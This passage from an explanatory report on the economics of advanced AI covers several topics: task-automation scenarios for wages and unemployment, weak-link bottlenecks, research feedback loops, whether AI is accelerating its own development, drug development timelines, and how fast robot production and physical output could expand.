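| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

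In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of the work that people do now, since 30 percent of that work is within its reach and people use it for 40 percent of that. Multiplying by the gain on each task and by the labour share gives the approximate rise in total factor productivity:

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent.

The 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, the 57 percent gain in the table. GDP rises by more than this because AI makes investment more profitable, so the country ends up with 14 percent more capital, such as machines and data centres, or 56 percent more in the extreme scenario. The two formulas for free tasks leave out this extra capital. It explains how GDP can rise by almost a third when AI does only 30 percent of people's work and is not free.

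That much new capital by 2030 is a bold assumption. Korinek and colleagues concede that five years of saving at historical rates would not supply it, but argue that investors around the world pay for data centres, which take only a year or two to build. If the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent above its path without AI, instead of 32 percent. The average wage would be 9 percent below its own path without AI, instead of 10 percent above it.

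Wages for mental and physical work diverge because the two are complements. When AI makes mental work cheaper, demand rises for everything used alongside it, including buildings and the electricians who wire them. AI does not help with the wiring, so the supply of electricians limits output and their pay rises. Many former office workers who would like to join them are unemployed for a time while they search for openings and learn the trade.

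The extreme scenario's unemployment figure depends on how quickly pay adjusts. If wages in cognitive jobs could fall at once as far as needed to preserve employment, they would be 42 percent lower than without AI, and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages hardly moved, 24 percent would be unemployed, but the rest would keep their pay. The harm to cognitive workers is large either way, and the model can be used to estimate its total size more reliably than how it divides between lower pay and unemployment.

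Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for the three scenarios and say that none can be ruled out, though the typical answers in their survey of American adults lead to results close to the substantial scenario. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of people's work and that people used it for about a tenth of that, so AI took part in roughly 1.4 percent of all work. By 2030, that share would have to triple to reach the modest scenario, grow nearly ninefold to reach the substantial one, and grow more than twentyfold to reach the extreme one. The three paths hardly separate before 2028, so it is hard to tell from economic statistics published in 2026 which one the country is on.

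In this model, AI has little effect through research. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

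It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It omits catastrophic risks, politics, financial crises and the possibility that unemployed people spend less and so put others out of work. Workers differ only in which of the two groups they belong to, so a junior copywriter and a surgeon count as the same kind of worker. Some of these omissions make the scenarios too cautious and others too optimistic.

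An earlier estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, made in 2024 and reported by Jones and Tonetti, was lower, suggesting that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the following decade. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario is only slightly more optimistic than Acemoglu's estimate. All these calculations multiply roughly the same two quantities, how much work AI affects and how much it saves on that work, but they use different values for them. Acemoglu chose his values when AI could handle only much shorter tasks than it can now, so his figure is best read as an estimate of what the AI of that time would do if it improved slowly.

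### From faster tasks to finished products

AI already speeds up individual tasks more than it raises the output of a person or a firm. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate, based on people's conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which implies that AI makes the tasks in those conversations about five times as productive. Field trials and data from leading firms point to gains of about 35 to 57 percent, and they start their scenarios from these lower numbers. Weak links would produce roughly this difference. Someone who uses AI to draft a report in ten minutes still has to find out what the client wanted, check the figures and persuade a manager to approve it.

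Programming is a good test, because AI is better at it than at most work and programmers leave detailed records. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

The constant-elasticity formula can reproduce those two numbers. If σ is 0.5, a 2.8-fold increase in coding raises releases by 30 percent when writing code makes up about 36 percent of the cost of a release. The rest would be tasks such as design, testing and deciding what to build. But a σ of 0.3 fits equally well if code makes up half of the cost, so the result supports the idea of weak links but does not measure how much they limit output. Part of the gap may also close with time, since a team that writes code faster this month may not release the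 product until next year. The flat downloads reflect a different limit, the hours people have to use software, which AI cannot increase by writing programs faster.

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better than they could. Ten years later, there are more radiologists and they earn more, as Jones points out. Hinton seems to have misjudged the job more than the software, since reading scans is only part of what radiologists do. Automating even three quarters of a job's tasks can raise the pay of the people who do the rest. By contrast, Jones expects Uber drivers' wages to fall because a self-driving car takes over the entire job. Radiology is only one profession, though, and better software could still prove Hinton right.

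### Objections to the weak-link models

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists treat as serious constraints. Optimists have several reasons to expect these constraints to give way sooner than the models suggest.

When a task limits output, inventors have more reason to find a way around it. If electricians became the most expensive part of building a house, builders would have a strong reason to buy factory-made walls with the wiring already inside. That design would remove most of the electrician's task, so builders would not need a robot to do it. Jones and Tonetti's simulations largely exclude this kind of invention. In them, each new idea improves machines by the same proportion at every task, so nobody can direct research towards the tasks that limit output. The list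 of tasks is also fixed, although people can find new ways of doing each one.

The best reply is that inventors have always had this incentive. Builders and factory owners have been trying to get rid of expensive labour for two centuries, and the growth rate of about 2 percent already includes their successes. Another economist, Ben Jones, goes further in KQED's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks (with Ben Jones)*. He argues from the history of innovation that automation never takes over everything, because it always creates new bottlenecks that only people can deal with. But the machines in that history could not do most mental work. The history shows that bottlenecks are common and hard to predict, but not that the next one will always need a person.

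A second objection is that AI is closer to a new kind of worker than to a new kind of machine. A combine harvester can only harvest, however cheap it becomes, but an AI that has finished a company's accounts can start on its contracts. Millions of copies could move to whichever mental task was limiting output that week. The objection applies to an example of weak links that Charles Jones gives in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers invert matrices (a standard calculation) very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Those decisions are also mental work, so a sufficiently capable AI could take them over too. Many weak links might then disappear within a few years of each other instead of one at a time.

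This is a strong objection to forecasts of slow, steady progress towards full cognitive automation, but it has much less force beyond that level. A task model already allows machines to replace people completely in any task, so it can include millions of AI office workers without any change to the formula. Output would still rise only 2.8-fold, before any new investment or invention, if they did all mental work for free, σ were 0.5 and every displaced person found equally productive physical work. Even a billion more copies of the software would add nothing, because they couldn't do physical work.

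The third objection is to using history to predict how fast automation will come. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. Jones and Tonetti describe their two simulations as extremes, but Jones's work with Korinek includes a faster one. In its extreme scenario for 2030, AI takes over between 8 and 9 percent of the remaining human work each year, about twice the rate that Jones and Tonetti take from the computer industry. Growth in that scenario is 15 percent at the start of 2030, compared with about 6 percent in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation. The extreme scenario is an assumption, not a forecast, but it shows that even Jones does not treat the computer industry's past as an upper limit.

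Jones replies that new technologies usually take longer than people expect. Self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years since a 2005 race between robot cars, even though driving is a single task. He adds in his slides that a change can take thirty years instead of five and still be enormous.

History is a poor guide to how fast AI will take over mental tasks, because no earlier machine could learn them in general. It is a better guide to what happens while other tasks remain unautomated, and the optimists have a weaker case against the models on that point. Growth of 30 percent a year by 2040 would probably need robots that could do most physical work by then, or a σ far above the values that Jones, Tonetti and Korinek use.

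## When AI does research: faster science, medicine and growth

Automating a task raises the level of output once, while research can keep raising it as long as there are ideas left to find. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios end in 2030, too early for AI's research to have much effect. But over several decades, most growth in income per person comes from new ideas, so an AI that found them faster could raise the growth rate.

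### Why growth has stayed steady

Let A be the level of technology and R the amount of research effort. In an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995, technology grows each year at the rate

g = cR^λ / A^β,

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because two laboratories working on the same problem often make the same discovery. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Old ideas also help people find new ones, as the microscope helped biologists. But when β is above zero, they do not help enough to keep growth going without more and more research. Studies of industries from farming to computer chips put β well above zero, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues.

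Suppose λ is 1 and β is 2. When technology becomes twice as good, the same research effort yields a quarter of the growth, so effort has to quadruple to keep growth where it was. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 2 percent. In general, technology's steady growth rate is λn/β, where n is the growth rate of research effort.

Growth returns to this rate after a disturbance. If a run of lucky discoveries pushed it to 3 percent, the difficulty of finding new ideas would grow faster than research effort, and growth would fall back towards 2 percent. This fits the American record, in which income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year while the number of researchers rose many times over. By the same logic, growth would fade if the number of researchers stopped rising.

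### When output can buy research

A rich country can hire more scientists, but only by taking people away from other work. If AI could do the research, the country could get more of it by building computers. The research would improve technology and raise output, and the extra output would pay for more computers to do further research.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out when such a loop speeds itself up. In one of their examples, machines do all the research, while producing goods still takes both machines and people. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually leads to x percent more machines. Research effort then rises with A^x, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to

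A^(λx − β).

Growth slows as technology advances if λx is smaller than β, but keeps accelerating, even with a constant population, if λx is larger.

The value of x depends on m, the machines' share of the cost of producing goods. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent, which pays for 1 percent more machines. Those raise output by another m percent, which pays for still more machines, and so on. The total is 1 + m + m² + …, or 1/(1−m). With λ at 1, β at 2 and growth starting at 2 percent a year, technology would double at these intervals:

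| Machines' share of production costs (m) | x | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 | 41 years | 59 years | 83 years |
| One half (the threshold) | 2 | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years |
| 60 percent | 2.5 | 29 years | 21 years | 15 years |

At 60 percent, the doublings come so fast that technology becomes infinite after 100 years, so the equation must stop being realistic before then. The three economies look so similar at first that anyone living in one would need decades of data to tell which it was.

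The example is optimistic about automation because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between machines and people. With a lower elasticity, the work that people still do would hold back the loop. Aghion and colleagues themselves conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on essential tasks that are hard to improve.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to several fields of research that help one another. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software or chip design speeds up discovery in the same field by 0.6 percent. Growth slows unless discovery speeds up at least in proportion to existing knowledge, so the threshold is 1 percent and neither field could sustain acceleration alone. If each improvement also speeds up discovery in the other field by 0.3 percent, the total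 is 0.9 percent and growth still fades. If it does so by 0.5 percent, the total is 1.1 percent and both fields accelerate.

They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, they assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other fields. Growth then becomes infinite within six years. Weak links do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The simulation is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but the six-year figure depends on the assumption that AI already does all software research, which it does not.

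### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Such a loop would probably start in AI research, because AI already does some of the work there and the output is mostly software. To estimate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration with no growth in staff or computing, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities and check whether the result is above 1.

The return to research is λ/β. They put it at about 1 because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and a tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points.

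The last quantity is how much each extra point raises research effort. To keep the loop going, those 7 points must roughly triple research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 percent per point. In early 2025 there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, when the best Claude model available or soon to be released scored about 16 points higher, engineers at Anthropic said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overstate such gains and because engineers'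 work is only part of research.

Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported a twelvefold gain, but that model is more capable, so the gain is spread over more points and does not prove that the loop has crossed the threshold. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, but this does not settle the matter either, because AI can speed up research without helping enough to keep it accelerating if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

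The evidence supports the verdict of "probably not yet," but only weakly, partly because the verdict also depends on an uncertain estimate of past progress. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency covers only the first stage of training. For the whole process, one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year. If that figure were used and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent a point, and the loop would already be strong enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of input achieves less and the threshold rises.

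Other measures show AI doing much more of the work, but not how much faster research goes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff moving from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. The code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared research decisions by AI and by its own researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, against 50 percent for models from 2025. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending is a better sign than lines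 of code that researchers find the agents useful, but neither measures discoveries.

Several things could stop the loop even after it crossed the threshold. New ideas in AI need testing, and by one estimate, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. A million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth in spurts, with AI rapidly improving one part of the process until another part limits progress. They also think AI could get better at an accelerating rate at tasks with checkable answers, including some of its own development, but not at most of the work the economy needs.

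Forethought, a research organisation, estimates the chance that each of three loops could sustain acceleration by itself once AI had automated the research. It gives about 50 percent for better AI software, 65 percent for better chip designs and 80 percent for producing more chips. These figures are judgements, and they suggest that the loops that depend on factories are more reliable, though they would be slower to start.

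Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Company staff have seen better models, but they have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI that is best at research for internal use, which may make it harder for outsiders to judge how likely explosive growth is.

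### Amodei's compressed century

An equation for the whole economy cannot show which fields would speed up most. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei approaches that question through what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much better a task is done when the people or machines doing it are smarter. Some research is held back by a lack of other things, so more intelligence would help it little, just as more pilots do little for an air force that is short of planes.

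Amodei lists five such limits. Cells, animals and people react at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Some fields lack data, so particle physicists have more theories than their accelerators can test. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws and habits slow new technology, as they did with nuclear power. Nobody can break the laws of physics. He thinks intelligence can get around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces a test on animals.

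Biology faces most of these limits, yet he expects his "country of geniuses" to speed it up at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He has in mind AI that does everything a biologist does, including analysing data, planning experiments and directing laboratory robots or human assistants.

Amodei argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Since most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, many AIs could pursue them at once. But Amodei doubts that a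 century of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments must follow others and laboratories take time to build.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that AI could make discoveries soon because past discoveries came late. At the time, bacteria had thousands of odd features that somebody had to test, and it is obvious only in hindsight which one was worth 25 years of attention. Cleverer scientists would waste fewer experiments, but nobody knows whether they would need only a tenth as many.

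Some of the medical forecasts also go beyond a continuation of past trends. Amodei thinks AI-driven medicine could cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, and notes that the death rate has been falling by about 2 percent a year. A century at that pace would cut it by 87 percent, and 50 years by 64 percent. He also suggests that life expectancy could double to 150, since it almost doubled in the twentieth century. But he acknowledges that most of that gain came from saving children. Further gains of that size would require slowing ageing. These forecasts are possible outcomes of very good research, but compressing a century of progress into a decade would not by itself make them likely.

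### Discoveries that AI has already made

Mathematics should be the easiest field to speed up, because a proof requires no experiments on cells or patients. The Next Web reported that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, but warned that the results without computer-checked Lean proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians also have to check that a Lean proof establishes the intended theorem and not a slightly different one. When hundreds of papers arrive at once, checking and understanding them becomes the bottleneck. The batch is strong evidence that AI can produce mathematics quickly, but much weaker evidence about how much of it is correct or important.

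AI's contribution is harder to identify in biology. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the enzyme system may still be a real discovery, but it does not show that AI did years of biology in weeks. Testing Amodei's forecast would require knowing how long the remaining work would have taken without Claude.

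### A drug, stage by stage

A new drug takes more than ten years to develop. The times below are round figures for illustration, and they vary a great deal from one disease to another:

| Stage | Years | What better thinking could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target, such as a protein that drives the disease | 2 | Reading the literature, forming hypotheses, choosing experiments | Growing cells and checking the hypotheses |
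| Designing a molecule that acts on the target | 2 | Most of the search | Making the best candidates and testing them |
| Tests in cells and animals | 1 | Choosing and designing the tests | Waiting for harm to appear |
| First trial in people, mainly for safety | 1 | Planning and paperwork | Raising doses step by step |
| Trial in some hundreds of patients | 2 | Choosing the dose and the patients | Recruiting patients and watching the disease |
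| Trial in up to several thousand patients | 3 | Planning and analysis | Recruitment, treatment and follow-up |
| Review by regulators | 1 | Preparing and reading the documents | Decisions that the law leaves to people |

If AI made the first two stages instantaneous, development would take eight years instead of twelve, a welcome gain but far less than a tenfold speedup.

AI could achieve more by raising the success rate of drug trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, mostly because they do not work well enough or are unsafe. If one in three succeeded, the same number of trials would produce more than three times as many drugs, even if no trial became shorter. Companies could also test many more drugs at the same time if they could find enough patients, doctors and money. These changes could produce a great many results, though the first would still take years to arrive.

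Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The statistics support him, because the number of patients a typical trial needs in each group is about 16/d², where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the usual variation between patients. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group. A drug three times as effective needs about 44, a ninth as many. He points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and thinks a very effective drug could go from start to finish in about a year.

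Much of his forecast depends on that one-year figure. Researchers usually need several tries, each building on what they learned about the human body from the last. Three one-year tries fit easily into a decade, but three eight-year tries would take 24 years.

The Covid vaccines are a favourable example, because the virus was spreading so fast that a trial could show within months whether they worked. Alzheimer's disease develops over decades, and a drug to prevent it has to be tested on people who are still healthy. Rare side effects are hard to detect even when a drug has a large benefit. A trial needs about 30,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one in 10,000. Regulators can accept less evidence for a drug that saves dying people than for one that healthy people would take for life.

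Researchers could shorten the longest trials by using biomarkers, measurable signs such as a protein in the blood that predict how a disease will develop. Amodei thinks reliable biomarkers may be the most important requirement for drugs against ageing. But a drug can improve a biomarker without improving anyone's health, and researchers have to follow patients for years to find out whether it does both. They would therefore need a long time to establish the first reliable biomarker of ageing, though they could then test later drugs much faster.

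Rentosertib, an AI-designed drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs, has also been quick to design and slow to test. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule, and the company says this took about 18 months. In a trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 who took a placebo. These groups are too small to show reliably that the drug works. The results appeared more than four years after the company chose the molecule, and rentosertib still needed a larger and longer trial.

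## Robots and factories: how fast physical production could expand

An AI that designed a house in a second would save the architect's fee, but builders would still have to dig the foundations, lay the bricks and wire the walls. Producing food and energy also takes physical work and equipment, however well software plans it. Because this physical work remains, full cognitive automation raises output at most 2.8-fold in the simple task model with σ at 0.5.

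Robots that could do the builders' work would save wages and could also build more robots. Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that the main limit on physical production has always been that nobody can manufacture workers. If the United States doubled its factories today, it would have no one to staff the new ones. So Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment.

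### Growth when machines build machines

Suppose that an economy's only input is capital, meaning its machines, buildings and robots. Each dollar of capital yields a dollars of output a year. People reinvest a share s of that output, and a share δ of the capital wears out. Capital, and output with it, then grows each year at the rate

g = sa − δ.

In this formula, growth doesn't slow as the economy gets bigger. In an economy that also needs workers, a falls as machines multiply. If machines account for 40 percent of costs and σ is 1, doubling the machines with the same workers multiplies output by only 2^0.4, or 1.32. Output per machine drops by a third, and by another third with the next doubling. Eventually, reinvestment is only enough to replace the machines that wear out, and output can grow no faster than the workforce and its technology allow.

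For a realistic value of a, Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, use American manufacturing, which produced about 48 cents of value in 2022 for every dollar of physical capital. With 5 percent of capital wearing out each year, a round figure for illustration, the formula gives:

| Output per dollar of capital | Share reinvested | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
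| 48 cents | 20% | 4.6% | 15 years |
| 48 cents | 50% | 19% | 4 years |
| 48 cents | 100% | 43% | 1.9 years |
| 96 cents | 50% | 43% | 1.9 years |
| 96 cents | 100% | 91% | 1.1 years |

Full automation would therefore not be enough for explosive growth. At 48 cents, a country would have to reinvest 73 percent of its output to grow by 30 percent a year. It could reach that rate while reinvesting less if robots ran the same factories day and night, because each machine would produce more.

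A fleet of one million robots that doubles every year passes one billion after ten years, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Half of those robots are added in the last year, and after five years there are only 32 million. If each doubling takes two years, the fleet reaches 32 million after ten years, and if each takes three years, it reaches about 10 million.

### Estimates of the doubling time

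In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to start later than rapid progress in software and to go more slowly at first. A company can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design. They divide the explosion into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, watching them through cameras and advising them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a twofold gain from bringing workers closer to the level of the best, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving to manual jobs. Their estimate is probably much too high, because they assume that materials and machines would keep up with the workers and that AI could fix most of the difference between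 firms. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI could close only about a third of the productivity gap between plants, because the rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement error.

Robots replace the human workers in the second stage, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the robots' first doubling would take. The first estimate assumes that each dollar of capital produces 48 cents of output a year, so capital could double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The second estimate assumes a robot that works day and night as well as an able person. It would do about $240,000 of work a year, so at a cost of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But new factories cost far more than space in existing ones, especially when built quickly,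 so they lengthen this estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it again because AI would lower the cost of the mental work in making robots.

Both methods' estimates of a year depend on a guess about how much AI would contribute. The note is rough by its own description, and it gives the answer as both "on the order of a year" and "a few years". The longer figure fits the historical record better. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and even solar panels, smartphones and electric cars took about two.

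Growth could speed up later, since most products become cheaper to make with experience. Davidson and Hadshar infer from other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling took a year, nine doublings would take just over five years instead of nine. But they have no trustworthy data on robots, and a single component that failed to get cheaper could limit the speedup.

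The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build almost anything. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the lower limit on doubling time. These animals show that complex things can copy themselves that fast, but they reproduce without having to build industrial equipment such as steel mills.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder relies less on analogies and starts from official tables that record what each of about 400 American industries buys from the others. He uses them to calculate the fastest an economy could grow if robots did all the work and all output went into expansion. With 2017 production methods, he estimates that it would double every 1.2 years, or every 2.1 years if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects. An economy that reinvested only half of its output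 would double about every 1.7 years.

Older production methods could allow even faster growth. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machinery, so a steel mill in 1947 needed less capital per ton than a modern one. If robots provided cheap labor, the older design could be better. Binder combines old and new methods with other savings, such as eliminating offices, and estimates doubling times of four to eight months.

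The economy in these calculations produces very few consumer goods. Machinery makes up 17 percent of its output, up from 1 percent today, and construction makes up 20 percent, up from 5 percent. Reaching that state would take years. Binder estimates that electricity production would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Physical goods would become more expensive at first because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output, which he thinks is possible within about a decade of full automation.

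Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is, according to a note on the Effective Altruism Forum introducing Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). The objection is right, because his figures are upper limits on how fast an economy could grow once it has automated everything. They do weaken the argument that growth will be slow because factories could not physically reproduce themselves any faster.

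### GATE

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation, covers both when machines would take over tasks and what would happen next. In the model, investment in chips, data centres and research produces "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better software. Using more of it to train AI extends the range of tasks AI can do, while using more to run AI adds digital workers to the tasks already within that range. Those workers, together with people and capital, produce the economy's output. An imaginary planner then divides the output between consumption and further investment to give people the most valuable consumption over time, taking into account the extra costs of expanding too quickly.

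Epoch AI's GATE model forecasts by default that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027, which now looks almost certain to be wrong. A sceptical podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, singles out this figure. *Announcing GATE* concedes that some of the model's predictions are unrealistic. For example, it immediately assigns 20 percent of world output to AI.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports results with three obstacles to growth added: investors are unsure whether AI will pay off, they ignore the benefits that their research brings to others, and displaced workers have trouble moving to other tasks. The world economy in the model still grows by 12 percent a year once AI does 40 percent of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation. Users can also change the value of σ, the cost of rapid investment, the limits on hardware and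 the amount of computing that full automation requires. Much of the timing depends on that last amount, which nobody knows.

GATE's most important omission for houses and food is robots. The model doesn't distinguish manual from mental tasks, and it assumes that software can replace any worker, even a bricklayer, without a robot body. It also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which makes its predicted growth too slow. Golub, an outside reviewer, praised it as a framework for linking AI and investment. It is more useful for that than for predicting how fast anyone could build factories.

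### Robots in 2026

Companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two estimates of world shipments in the first half of 2026, 19,100 and 22,000. It also reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped more than 30,000 in those six months. The figures may differ partly because sources disagree on whether a robot on wheels counts as a humanoid.

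One of the research firms behind these counts expects about 60,000 humanoid robots to ship in the whole year and 500,000 in 2030, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. Yearly production would then double about every 16 months, close to the pace that Binder and Davidson and Hadshar describe. But the world would have only about a million humanoids at the end of 2030, the starting number in the ten-year example of a doubling fleet.

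Few of today's robots do the work such a fleet would need to do. According to *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), about a third of the 2026 humanoids went into entertainment, 27 percent into research and data collection, 13 percent into manufacturing and 5 percent into logistics. An ninh Thủ đô puts the share in industrial and commercial uses at over 70 percent, though "commercial" could include trade shows, and its article adds that relatively few robots yet do economically valuable work.

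Robots' reliability matters more than their price. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, while McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the parts for a typical humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour. In an 11-month trial at a BMW plant, Figure's humanoids loaded more than 90,000 parts but worked only 1,250 hours, according to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*. A single robot running nonstop would have worked about 8,000. If a $30,000 robot worked 1,400 hours a year at half a person's speed, it would take 17 months to pay for itself, before counting repairs or supervision. At $100,000, it would take nearly five years and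 might wear out first.

Robot makers' promises have been a poor guide to their output. Tesla planned to build 5,000 humanoids in 2025, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, but it shipped no more than 500, according to figures reported by Xinhua. It may have kept others for its own use. Chinese production, however, has exceeded some forecasts. Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of 2026 Chinese shipments from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026).

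### What could slow the expansion

McKinsey describes a vicious circle in which suppliers will not build production lines for specialised robot parts while demand is low, and demand stays low while the parts are expensive. A robot that could do most manual work would break the circle because demand for it would be almost unlimited, as Denain and Rivière point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). Car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years in the Second World War, and 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* suggests that they could now switch to robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing about 1.5 tonnes. If half of that weight went into 80-kilogram robots, the factories could produce more than 800 million a year. But this calculation mainly shows that there would be enough steel, because it does not account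 for the difficulty of making precision gears and working hands.

Politics could also divide the supply chain. Chinese companies made more than 97 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). In late July, the United States banned imports of some of these robots and their components.

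Each robot also needs a computer to control it. Binder assumes that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, has about 30 times the computing power of a human brain. If each robot needs as much computing power as one brain, a billion robots would need 33 million servers, at a cost of $14 trillion. Together, the robots and servers would draw about 1.4 terawatts, or roughly 40 percent of the electricity the world now generates. The estimate of the brain's computing power could be a hundred times too low or too high. If it were that much too low, computing would be the main obstacle to building such a fleet.

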